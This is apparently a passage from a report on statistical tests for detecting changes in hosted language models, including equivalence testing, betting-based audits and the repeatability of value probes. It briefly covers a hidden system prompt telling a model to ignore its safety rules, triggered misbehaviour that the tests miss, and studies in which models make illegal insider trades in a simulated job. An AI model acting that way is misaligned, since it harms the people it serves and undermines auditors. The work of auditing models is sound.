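Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a measure called the *maximum mean discrepancy*. It needs a *kernel*, a function $k$ that scores how alike two texts are. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are answers from the old system and $y'_1$ and $y'_2$ are answers from the new one, then

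$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y_1, y_2)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y'_1, y'_2)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_1, y'_1)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over random draws. The first two terms measure how alike each system's answers are to one another, and the last measures how alike they are across the two systems. If the distributions are the same, the terms cancel. With a kernel that gives 1 for the same verdict and 0 otherwise, and true rates of 70% and 45%, the result is $0.58 + 0.505 - 2 \times 0.48 = 0.125$.

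For long texts, a kernel that counts only identical answers is almost useless, because two samples may not contain a single repeated text. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two texts have the same token:

$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

Here $L$ is the maximum length, and the sum counts the positions $i$ where the tokens match. The closely related Hamming distance counts mismatches.

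To measure the test's power, the researchers asked models to continue 25 snippets from Wikipedia and drew an average of ten samples per snippet. The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. It was much weaker against the mildest form of quantization. The researchers also lightly fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on programming examples and tested it on the unrelated Wikipedia task. After 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time.

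They then audited 31 commercial *endpoints* (addresses where customers send requests to a model) in the summer of 2024. Nine companies were using these to serve four of Meta's Llama models, whose original weights anyone could download for comparison. The test flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some of the flagged endpoints differed from Meta's weights as much as a different model would have. For example, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as the original was from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The reference sample can also come from the same endpoint at an earlier date, so the method can test a model against a recorded baseline.

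Stability Monitor, a system that Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe, watches endpoints over time. It first converts each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts lie close together. For each prompt it then computes the *energy distance* between the old embeddings $X$ and the new embeddings $Y$:

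$$2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X - Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X - X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y - Y'\rVert$$

where $X'$ and $Y'$ are further independent draws from the same two systems. The structure is that of the maximum mean discrepancy, with distances in place of similarities. If the tester codes two verdicts as 0 and 1, the running example gives 0.125 again. Stability Monitor adds up the distances over all prompts and finds a p-value by shuffling within each prompt. One fingerprint takes 800 short requests.

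In controlled trials, the researchers changed the model family, the version, the software that runs the model, the quantization or the temperature. The monitor detected most of these changes at the next hourly fingerprint, but needed 18 fingerprints to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it also flagged an endpoint run by the company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

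A daily test at the 5% level would produce about 18 false alarms a year from an unchanged system. Stability Monitor controls this by accumulating evidence across fingerprints with a method related to betting. After it flags a change, it uses the newest fingerprint as its baseline. That suits a customer who wants an alert for each new change, but a tester interested in drift should also keep the original fingerprint for comparison.

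### Ranks and single tokens

A tester who has a copy of the old model can make do with one answer per prompt from the new one. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, draw 100 answers to each prompt from the copy and give every answer a score, based on how highly the copy ranks each of its tokens among the possible next tokens. The rank of the new system's answer is then the share of the copy's answers with a lower score:

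$$r_i = \frac{b_i + U_i\, e_i}{m}$$

For prompt $i$, $b_i$ is the number of the copy's $m$ answers that score below the new system's answer, $e_i$ is the number that tie with it, and $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks the ties. If the two systems are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far $n$ ranks, sorted from smallest $r_{(1)}$ to largest $r_{(n)}$, depart from an even spread:

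$$\omega^2 = \left(r_{(1)} - \frac{1}{2n}\right)^2 + \left(r_{(2)} - \frac{3}{2n}\right)^2 + \dots + \left(r_{(n)} - \frac{2n-1}{2n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

The researchers imagined a dishonest provider that sends only some requests to an altered model, and they averaged the test's power over all possible shares of altered requests. When the alteration was a hidden system prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules, the average power was between 0.86 and 0.90, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for the maximum mean discrepancy with the same number of queries. Neither method could reliably detect milder quantization of two of the three models. Asking each question once also looks more like ordinary use than asking it ten times, which may make the test harder for a provider to spot, though the researchers haven't checked this.

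The method that uses the fewest tokens reads only the first token of each answer. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for *border inputs*, short prompts on which two or more tokens tie for the highest score. Near temperature 0, two tied tokens each appear about half the time. Dividing by the temperature magnifies any difference between their scores, so even a tiny difference makes one token appear almost every time. At a temperature of 0.001, a difference of 0.01 raises the higher-scoring token's probability from 50% to 99.995%. Border inputs are extreme examples of the tipping points that a tester looks for in value probes, except that their content doesn't matter.

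Their method, B3IT, tries random short prompts three times each and keeps those that give more than one first token. It samples each of these 50 times as a baseline. Later it samples them again and, in the simplest version, reports a change if any token appears in one sample and not in the other. If $k$ tokens tie and the two samples contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ answers, the probability of a false alarm is at most

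$$k\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{n_1} + k\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{n_2}$$

When two tokens are equally likely, three new answers from an unchanged model will all be the same 25% of the time, which puts their total variation distance from 50 baseline answers at about 0.5. The researchers therefore average the distance over five prompts. When they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, they counted a change only if the average rose above 0.5 and stayed there for at least four days. They found eight such changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

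In laboratory trials, B3IT detected even a single step of fine-tuning fairly well. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, while the test by Gao and colleagues cost $67 a year to come close to the same accuracy. In a wider survey of 131 endpoints, B3IT found border inputs on only 78%, and it failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible. It also works best at temperature 0, so it would be hard to use on Claude Fable 5.2, whose users cannot freely set the temperature.

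| Method | What the tester needs | Queries to the new system | Changes detected in trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Texts from both dates | About 250 | Quantization, watermarks, fine-tuning, replaced models |
| Energy distance (Stability Monitor) | Texts from both dates and an embedding model | 800, a few tokens each | New versions, different software, quantization, temperature |
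| Rank-based test | A running copy of the old model, with token probabilities | 100, one per prompt | Hidden system prompts, fine-tuning, heavy quantization |
| Border inputs (B3IT) | First tokens from both dates, at or near temperature 0 | 15, one token each | Very small changes to the weights, replaced models |

The customer whose vendor has retired the old model can use any of these tests except the rank-based one, if the baseline answers exist. An outside auditor of a closed model is usually in the same position. A developer with a snapshot can use any of them, so the choice depends on which changes matter.

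### Differences that have nothing to do with values

All four methods look for any difference between the distributions. Chauvin and colleagues say that change detection aims to trigger on any change, however small. A test can therefore correctly detect a difference without showing that values have changed. In the trials by Zhu and colleagues, the maximum mean discrepancy test rejected one provider's version of a Mistral model 100% of the time. They traced this to a missing space at the start of each answer, which had moved every character by one position. When they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%. Parasail's change of hardware is another example of a change that is not a change in values.

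Retraining a model almost certainly makes the hypothesis $P = Q$ false, because any update to the weights will shift some probabilities a little. A test with a large enough sample will therefore reject it. Such a test would keep flagging Composer, which changes several times a day. The finding that a few training steps on code affect the continuation of Wikipedia articles suggests that testers can't avoid these rejections by choosing prompts far from the subject of the update.

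The sensitive tests are more useful when they detect no change. If the model responds to border inputs as it did on day 0, its weights have probably not changed, and neither has any value that depends only on them. A customer could run B3IT every day for pennies and the full probe set only after an alarm. But B3IT would miss a change in what the assistant remembers about a client, because it doesn't run through the customer's account.

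To test for a change in values, the tester has to decide which differences between answers count and ignore the rest. Only the kernel has to change. If it gives 1 when two answers express the same verdict and 0 otherwise, the test ignores the missing space, the choice of words and the length of the answer. Rauba and colleagues compare embeddings, so their test responds only to differences that affect the similarity scores, and "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" count as nearly the same. This may be too loose for values, because an embedding model may place "I'll tell her daughter" close to "I won't tell her daughter", which has almost the same words but the opposite verdict.

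A narrower test can miss real differences. Gao and colleagues point out that a coarse measure such as pass or fail can give a distance of zero even when the distributions differ, which limits the test's power. A test that compares only verdicts would also miss a change in the reasons behind a choice or a new habit of hedging every promise. Each verdict carries much less information than the text it came from, which is one reason 20 answers per date were too few for the running example.

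Mistakes in assigning the verdicts weaken the test further. If a judge model mislabels one answer in ten at random, true rates of 70% and 45% look like 66% and 46%. The gap shrinks from 25 points to 20, and the tester needs about 60% more answers for the same power. A judge that errs more often on the new version's style is worse, because it can create a gap where none exists. A tester who stores the full texts from both dates can relabel them later with a better judge or finer categories, without rerunning the old system.

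## Showing that two models are close enough

In the running example, the assistant kept its client's secret 14 times out of 20 on day 0 and 9 times out of 20 on day 180, and the permutation test found no significant difference. To see how little that result establishes, the tester can compute a 95% confidence interval, the range of true changes that fit the data reasonably well. The measured fall is 25 points, with a standard error of

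$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{20} + \frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{20}} \approx 0.151$$

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 55. The data are consistent both with an assistant that hasn't changed and with one that used to keep most secrets and now betrays most of them.

Even identical counts wouldn't show that the two models are close. If the assistant had kept the secret 14 times out of 20 on both dates, the interval for the difference would still extend 28 points on either side of zero. If a test treats failure to detect a difference as evidence of no change, a developer who wants that result does best to collect very few answers, which is a bad incentive in a safety test.

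### Making the difference the thing to disprove

Drug regulators had this problem long before AI developers did. A company that sells a generic drug has to show that the drug delivers about as much of the active substance to the blood as the original does. For years the standard method was to test for a difference at the 5% level and, if there was no significant difference, to check that the study had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference large enough to matter.

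Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, showed that the power approach can favor imprecise measurements. Suppose that 20 units is the smallest difference between two drugs that matters, and a study of a dozen people measures a difference of 10 units. If the standard error is 6, the difference isn't significant and the power is adequate, so the drugs count as equivalent. If the standard error is 2, the difference is significant, so the drugs don't count as equivalent, even though this study gives much better evidence that the true difference is below 20.

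Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, compared this with a procedure that starts from the opposite assumption. The hypothesis to reject is that the two drugs differ by at least the tolerance. For an assistant that keeps a secret at rate $p_A$ on the first date and $p_B$ on the second, with tolerance $\varepsilon$, the hypotheses are

$$H_0: |p_A - p_B| \ge \varepsilon \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: |p_A - p_B| < \varepsilon$$

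The tester splits $H_0$ into two parts, a fall of at least $\varepsilon$ and a rise of at least $\varepsilon$, and tests each at the 5% level. If $\hat d$ is the measured change and $SE$ its standard error, the tester concludes that the rates are equivalent only if

$$\frac{\hat d + \varepsilon}{SE} \ge 1.645 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\varepsilon - \hat d}{SE} \ge 1.645$$

These are the *two one-sided tests*. A small study needs a cut-off slightly higher than 1.645. The tests reverse both conclusions in the drug example, since the imprecise study fails and the precise one passes.

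*Multiple testing* (2026) explains why these two tests don't need the usual correction for the added risk of a false rejection. The rate can't have both risen and fallen by 5 points, so at most one of the two hypotheses is true, and the tester can wrongly reject at most one. The procedure is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each end has its own 5% risk of error.

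A system that fails this test may still be unchanged. Schuirmann stresses that failing to reject the hypothesis of non-equivalence means only that nobody has yet shown equivalence, and a larger study might show it.

The procedure also solves a problem with very sensitive tests, which flag any retrained model because retraining always shifts some probabilities. Suppose the assistant keeps the secret 50% of the time on day 0 and 48% on day 180, with 10,000 answers on each date. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 0.6 to 3.4 points. The rates differ significantly but are equivalent at a tolerance of 5 points.

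### How many answers it takes

If nothing has changed, the number of answers needed on each date to show equivalence with 80% power is about

$$n = \frac{2\,p\,(1-p)\,(1.645 + 1.282)^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $p$ is the rate at which the assistant gives the verdict. The 1.645 is the cut-off for a 5% error. The 1.282 allows a 10% chance of failing because the measured change is too high by luck and another 10% because it is too low, which together use up the 20% that a power of 80% leaves. For a verdict near 50%:

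| Tolerance | Answers needed on each date |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 430 |
| 5 points | 1,700 |
| 3 points | 4,800 |
| 1 point | 43,000 |

With 1,700 answers on each date, the 90% interval extends about 2.8 points either side of the measured change. A measured fall of 2 points passes because the interval reaches only 4.8, but a fall of 3 points doesn't because it reaches 5.8.

The table's figures are for an assistant that hasn't changed at all. If its true rate has moved by 2 points, which a tolerance of 5 allows, the tester needs about 3,400 answers on each date for the same power. If it has moved by 4 points, the tester needs about 31,000. The tester needs fewer answers on probes where the assistant nearly always answers the same way, about 325 on each date if the rate stays at 95%. But at that rate, a tolerance of 5 points would allow the assistant to betray twice as many secrets as before.

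Behavioural equivalence requires a match on every probe, which takes far more answers to show than a match on average. To show that the average rate over 100 probes moved by less than 5 points, the tester needs only 17 answers per probe on each date. To show it for each of the 100 separately, with an 80% chance that an unchanged assistant passes them all, the tester needs about 4,400 per probe, or 440,000 in total, on each date. The significance level doesn't need a correction for the number of probes. If one probe has changed by more than the tolerance, the tester can wrongly declare equivalence only if that probe passes its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

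### Auditing by betting

All these calculations fix the number of answers in advance. If a tester instead checks for significance after every batch and stops when a difference appears, each check is another chance of a false alarm. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that lets testers check the results as often as they like and stop at any time.

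The test needs a *behaviour score*, a function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number from 0 to 1. It might measure how toxic the answer is, or it might be 1 if the assistant keeps the secret and 0 if it tells. Over many random prompts, each system produces a distribution of scores, $P_A$ or $P_B$, and the hypothesis to reject is that the two are close:

$$H_0: D(P_A, P_B) \le \varepsilon$$

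The distance $D$ is the largest average gap that any function $\phi$ from a chosen family of small neural networks can create between the two systems' scores:

$$D(P_A, P_B) = \sup_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(b_A) - \phi(b_B)\big]$$

$b_A$ and $b_B$ are the scores of the two systems' answers to the same prompt. The absolute value of every $\phi$ must stay within a fixed limit below ½. If that limit is close to ½ and each score is either 0 or 1, $D$ is almost exactly the difference between the rates at which the two systems score 1.

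Now imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the systems differ. On each prompt, both systems answer, and the gambler's wealth is multiplied by the *betting score*

$$S = \frac{1 + \phi(b_A) - \phi(b_B)}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The network $\phi$ learns only from earlier prompts, so the gambler places each bet before seeing the result. Suppose $\phi$ is 0.25 for an answer that keeps the secret and −0.25 for one that tells, and the tolerance is zero. If the old version keeps the secret and the new one tells, the gambler's wealth grows by half. If the reverse happens, it falls by half. If the two versions agree, it stays the same. When the assistant hasn't changed, the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely, so on average the gambler gains nothing.

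Dividing by $e^\varepsilon$ allows for the tolerated difference. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the numerator averages at most $1 + \varepsilon$, which is never more than $e^\varepsilon$, so no betting strategy has an expected profit. An inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939 then implies that the gambler's wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20. The tester reports a change when wealth reaches 20, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% however long they watch.

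In the running example, with true rates of 70% and 45% and no tolerance, wealth grows by about 6% per prompt and reaches 20 after about 48 prompts. The real test needs more prompts because the network first has to learn how to bet. With a tolerance of 5 points, the division cancels most of that growth, and wealth takes about 240 prompts to reach 20.

For smaller changes, the division can cancel all of the growth in wealth. Suppose the rate moves from 50% to 60%, a change of twice the tolerance. The best bet gains about 1% per prompt and the division takes away 5%, so wealth shrinks and the tester will almost certainly never detect the change. Richter and colleagues prove that the test eventually detects any change beyond the tolerance, but the proof assumes that the bets can still grow the gambler's wealth after the division, which they can't do here. A tester can fix this by limiting the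 bets beforehand. If $\phi$ has to stay between −0.05 and 0.05, a tolerance of 5 points corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.005$, and the test would detect the move from 50% to 60% after roughly 1,200 prompts.

Richter and colleagues first tried the test with the tolerance set to zero. They took three open models of 7 to 8 billion weights (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral) and fine-tuned each on unsafe answers, saving ten versions along the way. A commercial tool scored the toxicity of the models' answers. Even for the versions closest to the original Llama 3, the test detected the change in almost 80% of runs with up to 2,000 prompts. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

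They also tried repeating an ordinary test after every batch. Its false alarm rate rose to 8.3% for two of the three models, while their method's rate was at most 4.2%. With 24 runs per model, those rates amount to two false alarms and one, so the method's mathematical guarantee is a better reason to trust it than this experiment.

In a second experiment, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, none of which asked for toxic text, and all five versions became more toxic. The version trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences was the most toxic, exceeding even a deliberately "uncensored" model. They set the tolerance at 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 and itself with different sampling settings. At that tolerance, the test flagged all five versions in every run of 4,000 prompts. It flagged fewer at wider tolerances, as it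 should.

The translation experiments show how much the test's result depends on the tolerance. Richter and colleagues used as their tolerance the difference between Llama 3's translations with and without worked examples in the prompt, and tested whether another model, Aya-23-8B, differed from Llama 3 by more than that. The examples raised Llama 3's average score only from 0.168 to 0.177, on a scale measuring overlap with a reference translation. Aya scored 0.297, and the test detected the difference in nearly every run after only 100 prompts.

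They then repeated the comparison with larger models. This time the worked examples raised Llama's score from 0.079 to 0.121, which made the tolerance about eight times as wide. Aya scored 0.123, more than 50% higher than Llama without examples, but the test detected no difference in ten runs of up to 600 prompts.

The test can reject the hypothesis that the models differ by no more than the tolerance but never confirm it, so the lack of a rejection doesn't show that the models translate alike. The difference may be within the tolerance, 600 prompts may have been too few to detect a larger one, or the gambler may have bet badly. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test isn't designed for highly isolated changes, such as misbehaviour that needs a trigger, and that it needs a score for the behaviour in question, which may be hard to devise for something like deception.

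To show by betting that two systems are close enough, the gambler bets against the hypothesis that they differ by at least the tolerance. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, give a betting version of the two one-sided tests and extend it to data that arrive over time. A tester who uses it can stop as soon as the gambler has won enough, and claim that the change is smaller than the tolerance.

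### Small averages and large changes

Even when a test soundly shows that two models' averages are close, their answers to single probes may differ widely. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, had 47 people rate ten models' answers to 62 questions against experts' reference answers. ("Drift" in their title means distance from the reference, not change over time.) Claude's answers deviated from the references by 47.0% on average and Gemini's by 49.4%. But on professional knowledge questions, the figures were 45.9% and 82.7%, and across all 62 questions the two models' scores were almost uncorrelated.

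Clinical psychologists have a tool for this problem, because a therapy can help patients on average while some get worse. The *Reliable Change Index*, which Jacobson and Truax introduced in 1991, divides one patient's change by the change that measurement error alone would typically produce. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, applies it to language models, with each test question in the role of a patient. If a model answers a question correctly at rate $p_1$ before an update and $p_2$ after it, the index is

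$$\text{RCI} = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{S_{\text{diff}}}, \qquad S_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{SEM_1^2 + SEM_2^2}, \qquad SEM = SD\,\sqrt{1 - r}$$

$SD$ is the spread of the rates across questions, and $r$ is the reliability, which measures how well the two halves of the repeated answers agree (1 is perfect agreement). An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change.

Cacioli asked two pairs of small open models 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics, ten times each. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, average accuracy rose only from 44.9% to 47.7%, but it reliably improved on 15.3% of the questions and reliably fell on 12.7%. The median change on these questions was 90 percentage points, so a typical one went from nearly always wrong to nearly always right or the reverse. Qwen 3 improved in three subjects and got worse in law. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than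 Llama 3 but got worse in physics.

The index needs more care than Cacioli gives it, because it uses the same $S_{\text{diff}}$ for every question. For the Llama pair, a shift of two answers in ten counts as reliable, but a question that both versions answer correctly half the time would show a shift that large by chance in about 50% of comparisons. The shared value is too small for questions that a model answers inconsistently, although Cacioli considers it conservative because an analysis that varied it by difficulty found even more changes. The paper also gives two different counts of changed questions for Llama, 426 and 591. The Qwen result is much more convincing, since noise can't explain changes of 90 points.

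These tests measured knowledge, and values may not change in the same way. But an assistant whose average discretion held steady at 70% could have changed just as much on individual probes. A tester who applies the index to value probes should use each probe's own sampling error. For a probe with a rate of 50% and ten answers per date, a difference has to exceed about 44 percentage points to count as a change.

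### What tolerance costs

Computer scientists have worked out how much harder it is to allow a tolerance when the systems can give many different answers. *Closeness testing* asks the tester to distinguish two identical distributions from two that are at least $\varepsilon_2$ apart. *Tolerant testing* asks the tester to distinguish distributions at most $\varepsilon_1$ apart from ones at least $\varepsilon_2$ apart. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, show that with $k$ possible answers and no tolerance, the number of samples grows as

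$$\max\left\{\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\varepsilon_2^2},\; \frac{k^{2/3}}{\varepsilon_2^{4/3}}\right\}$$

A tolerance adds a second term. Writing $\rho$ for $\varepsilon_1 / \varepsilon_2^2$, this term is, up to a logarithmic factor,

$$k \max(\rho, \rho^2)$$

The difference is large when $k$ is large. With a million possible answers, and leaving aside constants and the distances themselves, testing for exact closeness takes on the order of 10,000 samples. Allowing a tolerance half as wide as the distance to detect raises this to about 70,000. A language model can write far more than a million different texts, so showing that two models' complete response distributions are close is infeasible without further assumptions. With only two or three possible verdicts, $k$ is too small to matter, and samples are needed only to tell a change just inside the tolerance from one just outside it.

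These results concern tests that start by assuming the systems are close, like the one by Richter and colleagues. In *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses*, Kania, Manole and colleagues (2025) prove that reversing the hypotheses, as an equivalence test does, changes the difficulty by at most a constant factor. Their proof covers the simpler case in which the tester knows one of the distributions exactly. They also describe a "free tolerance regime", in which the tolerance is small enough that the test is no harder than one with no tolerance. A tester can therefore often ignore differences as small as the numerical noise of a busy server without collecting more answers.

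### Choosing the tolerance

The 5-point tolerance in these examples is arbitrary, and changing it can change the result. Eight of the ten models that Aledhari and colleagues studied had averages between 77.6% and 80.5%. All 28 pairs of these eight models passed as equivalent with a tolerance of 5 points, but four pairs failed with a tolerance of 3.

One way to justify a tolerance is to compare it with ordinary variation. Richter and colleagues compared theirs with the variation across sampling settings and across prompts. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a tolerance of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that, and also reported results for 5 and 7 points. This approach can show that a change is within ordinary variation, but not that it is harmless. It also makes the test more lenient for systems whose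 answers vary more, which is why the test didn't flag the larger Aya model.

For values, the consequences of a change are a better guide to how much change to allow. Schuirmann insisted that the limits for drugs should be set by experts in medicine, "not by the statistician!" If clients ask the assistant to keep something private 10,000 times a month, a fall of 5 percentage points in how often it does so means 500 more failures a month. The people who run the service, or their clients, can judge whether that is acceptable, and they should do so before anyone sees the results.

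Koobs and Koning doubt that anyone can usually justify a single tolerance. They propose reporting the smallest tolerance at which the data would show equivalence, which is an upper limit on the true change at 95% confidence. With the running example's 20 answers per date, this limit is about 50 points. With 1,700 answers per date and a measured fall of 2 points, it is 4.8 points. A care company that could accept 500 extra betrayals a month and a client who could accept 50 can then use the same report.

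Critics have objected that a tolerance taken from the data isn't a real test, because the data will always pass it. Ng, one of these critics, pointed out in 2003 that an identical repeat of the experiment would pass at the same tolerance only half the time. Koobs and Koning answer that a guaranteed upper limit is more useful to someone making a decision than a pass at an arbitrary figure. Their answer seems right for a report with many readers, but a developer who has to release or withhold an update still needs a cutoff, and one chosen after the results are in is easy to adjust to get the desired outcome.

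*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) presents such limits as "exclusion bounds", not as declarations of equivalence. It treats one result as inconclusive because the limit was too wide to be useful. It also notes that the bounds don't rule out smaller changes adding up over repeated rounds, so each version still needs to be compared with the original baseline.

No single tolerance suits a probe set in which most questions are minor and one is about sedating a client without her consent. A five-point tolerance on that probe would let the rate of unacceptable answers rise from 0% to 5%. Giving the probe more weight in an average hardly helps. If it counts ten times as much as each of 99 others, that rise moves the average by less than half a point.

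The grave probe needs its own upper limit but no lower one, since sedating fewer people is not a problem. The limit should apply to the rate itself, not to the change since day 0. If the assistant sedated clients without consent 2% of the time on day 0, matching that rate on day 180 would not be reassuring. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 answers with no case of sedation without consent.

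Suppose that 5 of 100 probes are grave. Testing them this way takes 15,000 answers from the new version. For the other 95, the tester can show that the average across them moved by less than 5 points with 18 answers per probe, about 1,700 in all. The tester also retests any probe that shifts by more than 50 points, which would rarely happen if the assistant had not changed. The total is under 17,000 answers, compared with 440,000 for showing that each of the 100 probes moved by less than 5 points. But a change of 30 points on one of the 95 minor probes could easily go unnoticed, so the tester has to be right about which probes are minor.

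## How repeatable value questionnaires and moral dilemmas are

A tolerance of 5 points is useful only if two runs of an unchanged system usually score within 5 points of each other. The difference between such runs is the *noise floor*, and a tester has to know it before attributing a difference in scores to an update. Psychologists have the same problem with personality tests, and their methods for checking repeatability also work for language models, with some changes.

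### Reliability in people and in models

*Test-retest reliability* is how closely an unchanged subject's results match when it takes the same test twice. Psychologists usually leave some weeks between sittings, because people who remember their earlier answers tend to repeat them. A model in a fresh conversation with memory switched off can't remember its earlier answers, so the tester can repeat the test a minute later. The second sitting is another draw from the same response distributions. High agreement means that on most probes the model gives the same verdict nearly every time.

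The vendor of a hosted model may change something over several weeks, so a retest after a month can mix noise with real change. An immediate retest measures the noise alone.

*Parallel forms* are versions of a test that differ in wording but should give the same result. Psychologists use them partly because people who retake a test may remember their earlier answers. A model without memory won't, but its answers can depend on details of wording that most people would ignore, so parallel forms are even more important for models than for people.

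*Internal consistency* is how far questions about the same trait go together. Ten questions about discretion are consistent if people who score high on one of them tend to score high on the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_T^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of questions, $s_i^2$ is the variance of the scores on question $i$ across respondents, and $s_T^2$ is the variance of their total scores. If scores on the questions rise and fall together, $s_T^2$ is much larger than the sum of the $s_i^2$, and alpha approaches 1.

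Cronbach's alpha makes sense only across a range of different models or versions, because a single model is only one respondent. Treating 100 runs of one model as 100 respondents gives a misleading result. If a tester asks each question of a ten-question discretion scale in its own conversation, chance variation in one answer is unrelated to chance variation in another. The variance of the total score then equals the sum of the variances of the separate answers, and alpha comes out near zero however well the questions measure discretion. If the tester asks all ten questions in one conversation, the model sees its earlier answers and may stay consistent with them, which can raise alpha for reasons unrelated to values.

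### The smallest change a test can detect

Suppose the tester puts $N$ two-way questions to the assistant once on each date, and an unchanged assistant would give a different verdict the second time on a share $f$ of them. If nothing has changed, a flip from "keep the secret" to "tell" is exactly as likely as the reverse, so most flips cancel out in the overall rate. The remaining difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{f/N}$. The smallest measured change that reaches significance at the 5% level is therefore about

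$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{f}{N}}$$

With 1,000 questions, a measured change must be at least 2.4 percentage points to reach significance for a model with a flip rate of 14.4%, and at least 0.7 points for one with a flip rate of 1.2%. Both rates come from real models. A true change has to be somewhat larger to have an 80% chance of being detected, about 3.4 points for the noisier model. With only 100 questions, the significance threshold for that model rises to 7.4 points. The Reliable Change Index serves a similar purpose for a single probe.

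The formula covers only random flips. If the wording or the procedure differs between the two dates, many answers may shift in the same direction, and asking more questions won't remove that shift.

### Asking the same question again

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put twenty moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 1.35 million trials. Huang sent thousands of the prompts again, word for word, to three of the models between three days and four weeks later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 97.5% and GPT-5.6 Luna 85.6%. These figures exclude the 19% to 26% of pairs in which at least one reply had no readable answer.

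Luna changed its answer in 755 of 5,251 pairs, but its average stance shifted by only 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95% interval from −0.024 to 0.026. That interval is about 1.25 percentage points either way, close to the 1.0 that the formula gives for 5,251 questions. A model that is unsteady on single questions can thus have a very steady average. This helps a tester who cares about overall discretion, but not one worried about a single high-stakes probe.

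Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. The researchers ran each post three times at a temperature of 0.4. All three verdicts agreed in 96.1% of cases for GPT-4.1 and 86.6% for DeepSeek V3.

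Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, measured how often models make an illegal insider trade in a simulated job. They ran six batches of 300 trials at a fixed temperature, and the rate varied by 3 to 10 points between batches. Random sampling could explain most of this, since at a true rate of 50% the highest and lowest of six such batches differ by about 7 points on average. But the spread was no smaller at temperature 0, so numerical noise probably contributes too.

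Temperature had a much larger effect. DeepSeek V3.1 made the trade in 5.3% of trials at temperature 0 and 53.3% at 0.6. A tester who saved the answers but not the temperature could easily mistake a change in temperature for a change in the model.

### A retest in which the models wrote the questions

Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, asked eight models, all run at temperature 0, to choose between pairs of ten basic values, such as security and tradition, in seven fields including medicine and defence. When Lee repeated some of the questions after a reported three to four weeks, the models made the same choice in 91.7% to 98.6% of cases. But when each model answered five versions of the same conflict, all five choices agreed in only 57.4% to 69.2% of cases. Lee concludes that the models' values vary mainly with how a story frames the conflict, and much less through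 randomness.

That conclusion depends on how Lee built the test. Each prompt named a field, two values, a level of severity and a deadline, and told the model to invent a story that fitted them and then choose. The retest repeated the same prompt at temperature 0, so the model probably wrote much the same story again. For the five versions it wrote five different stories, which may have differed in ways that matter morally. A model isn't necessarily unstable if it puts security above tradition in a story about a bomb threat and tradition above security in a story about the date of a festival.

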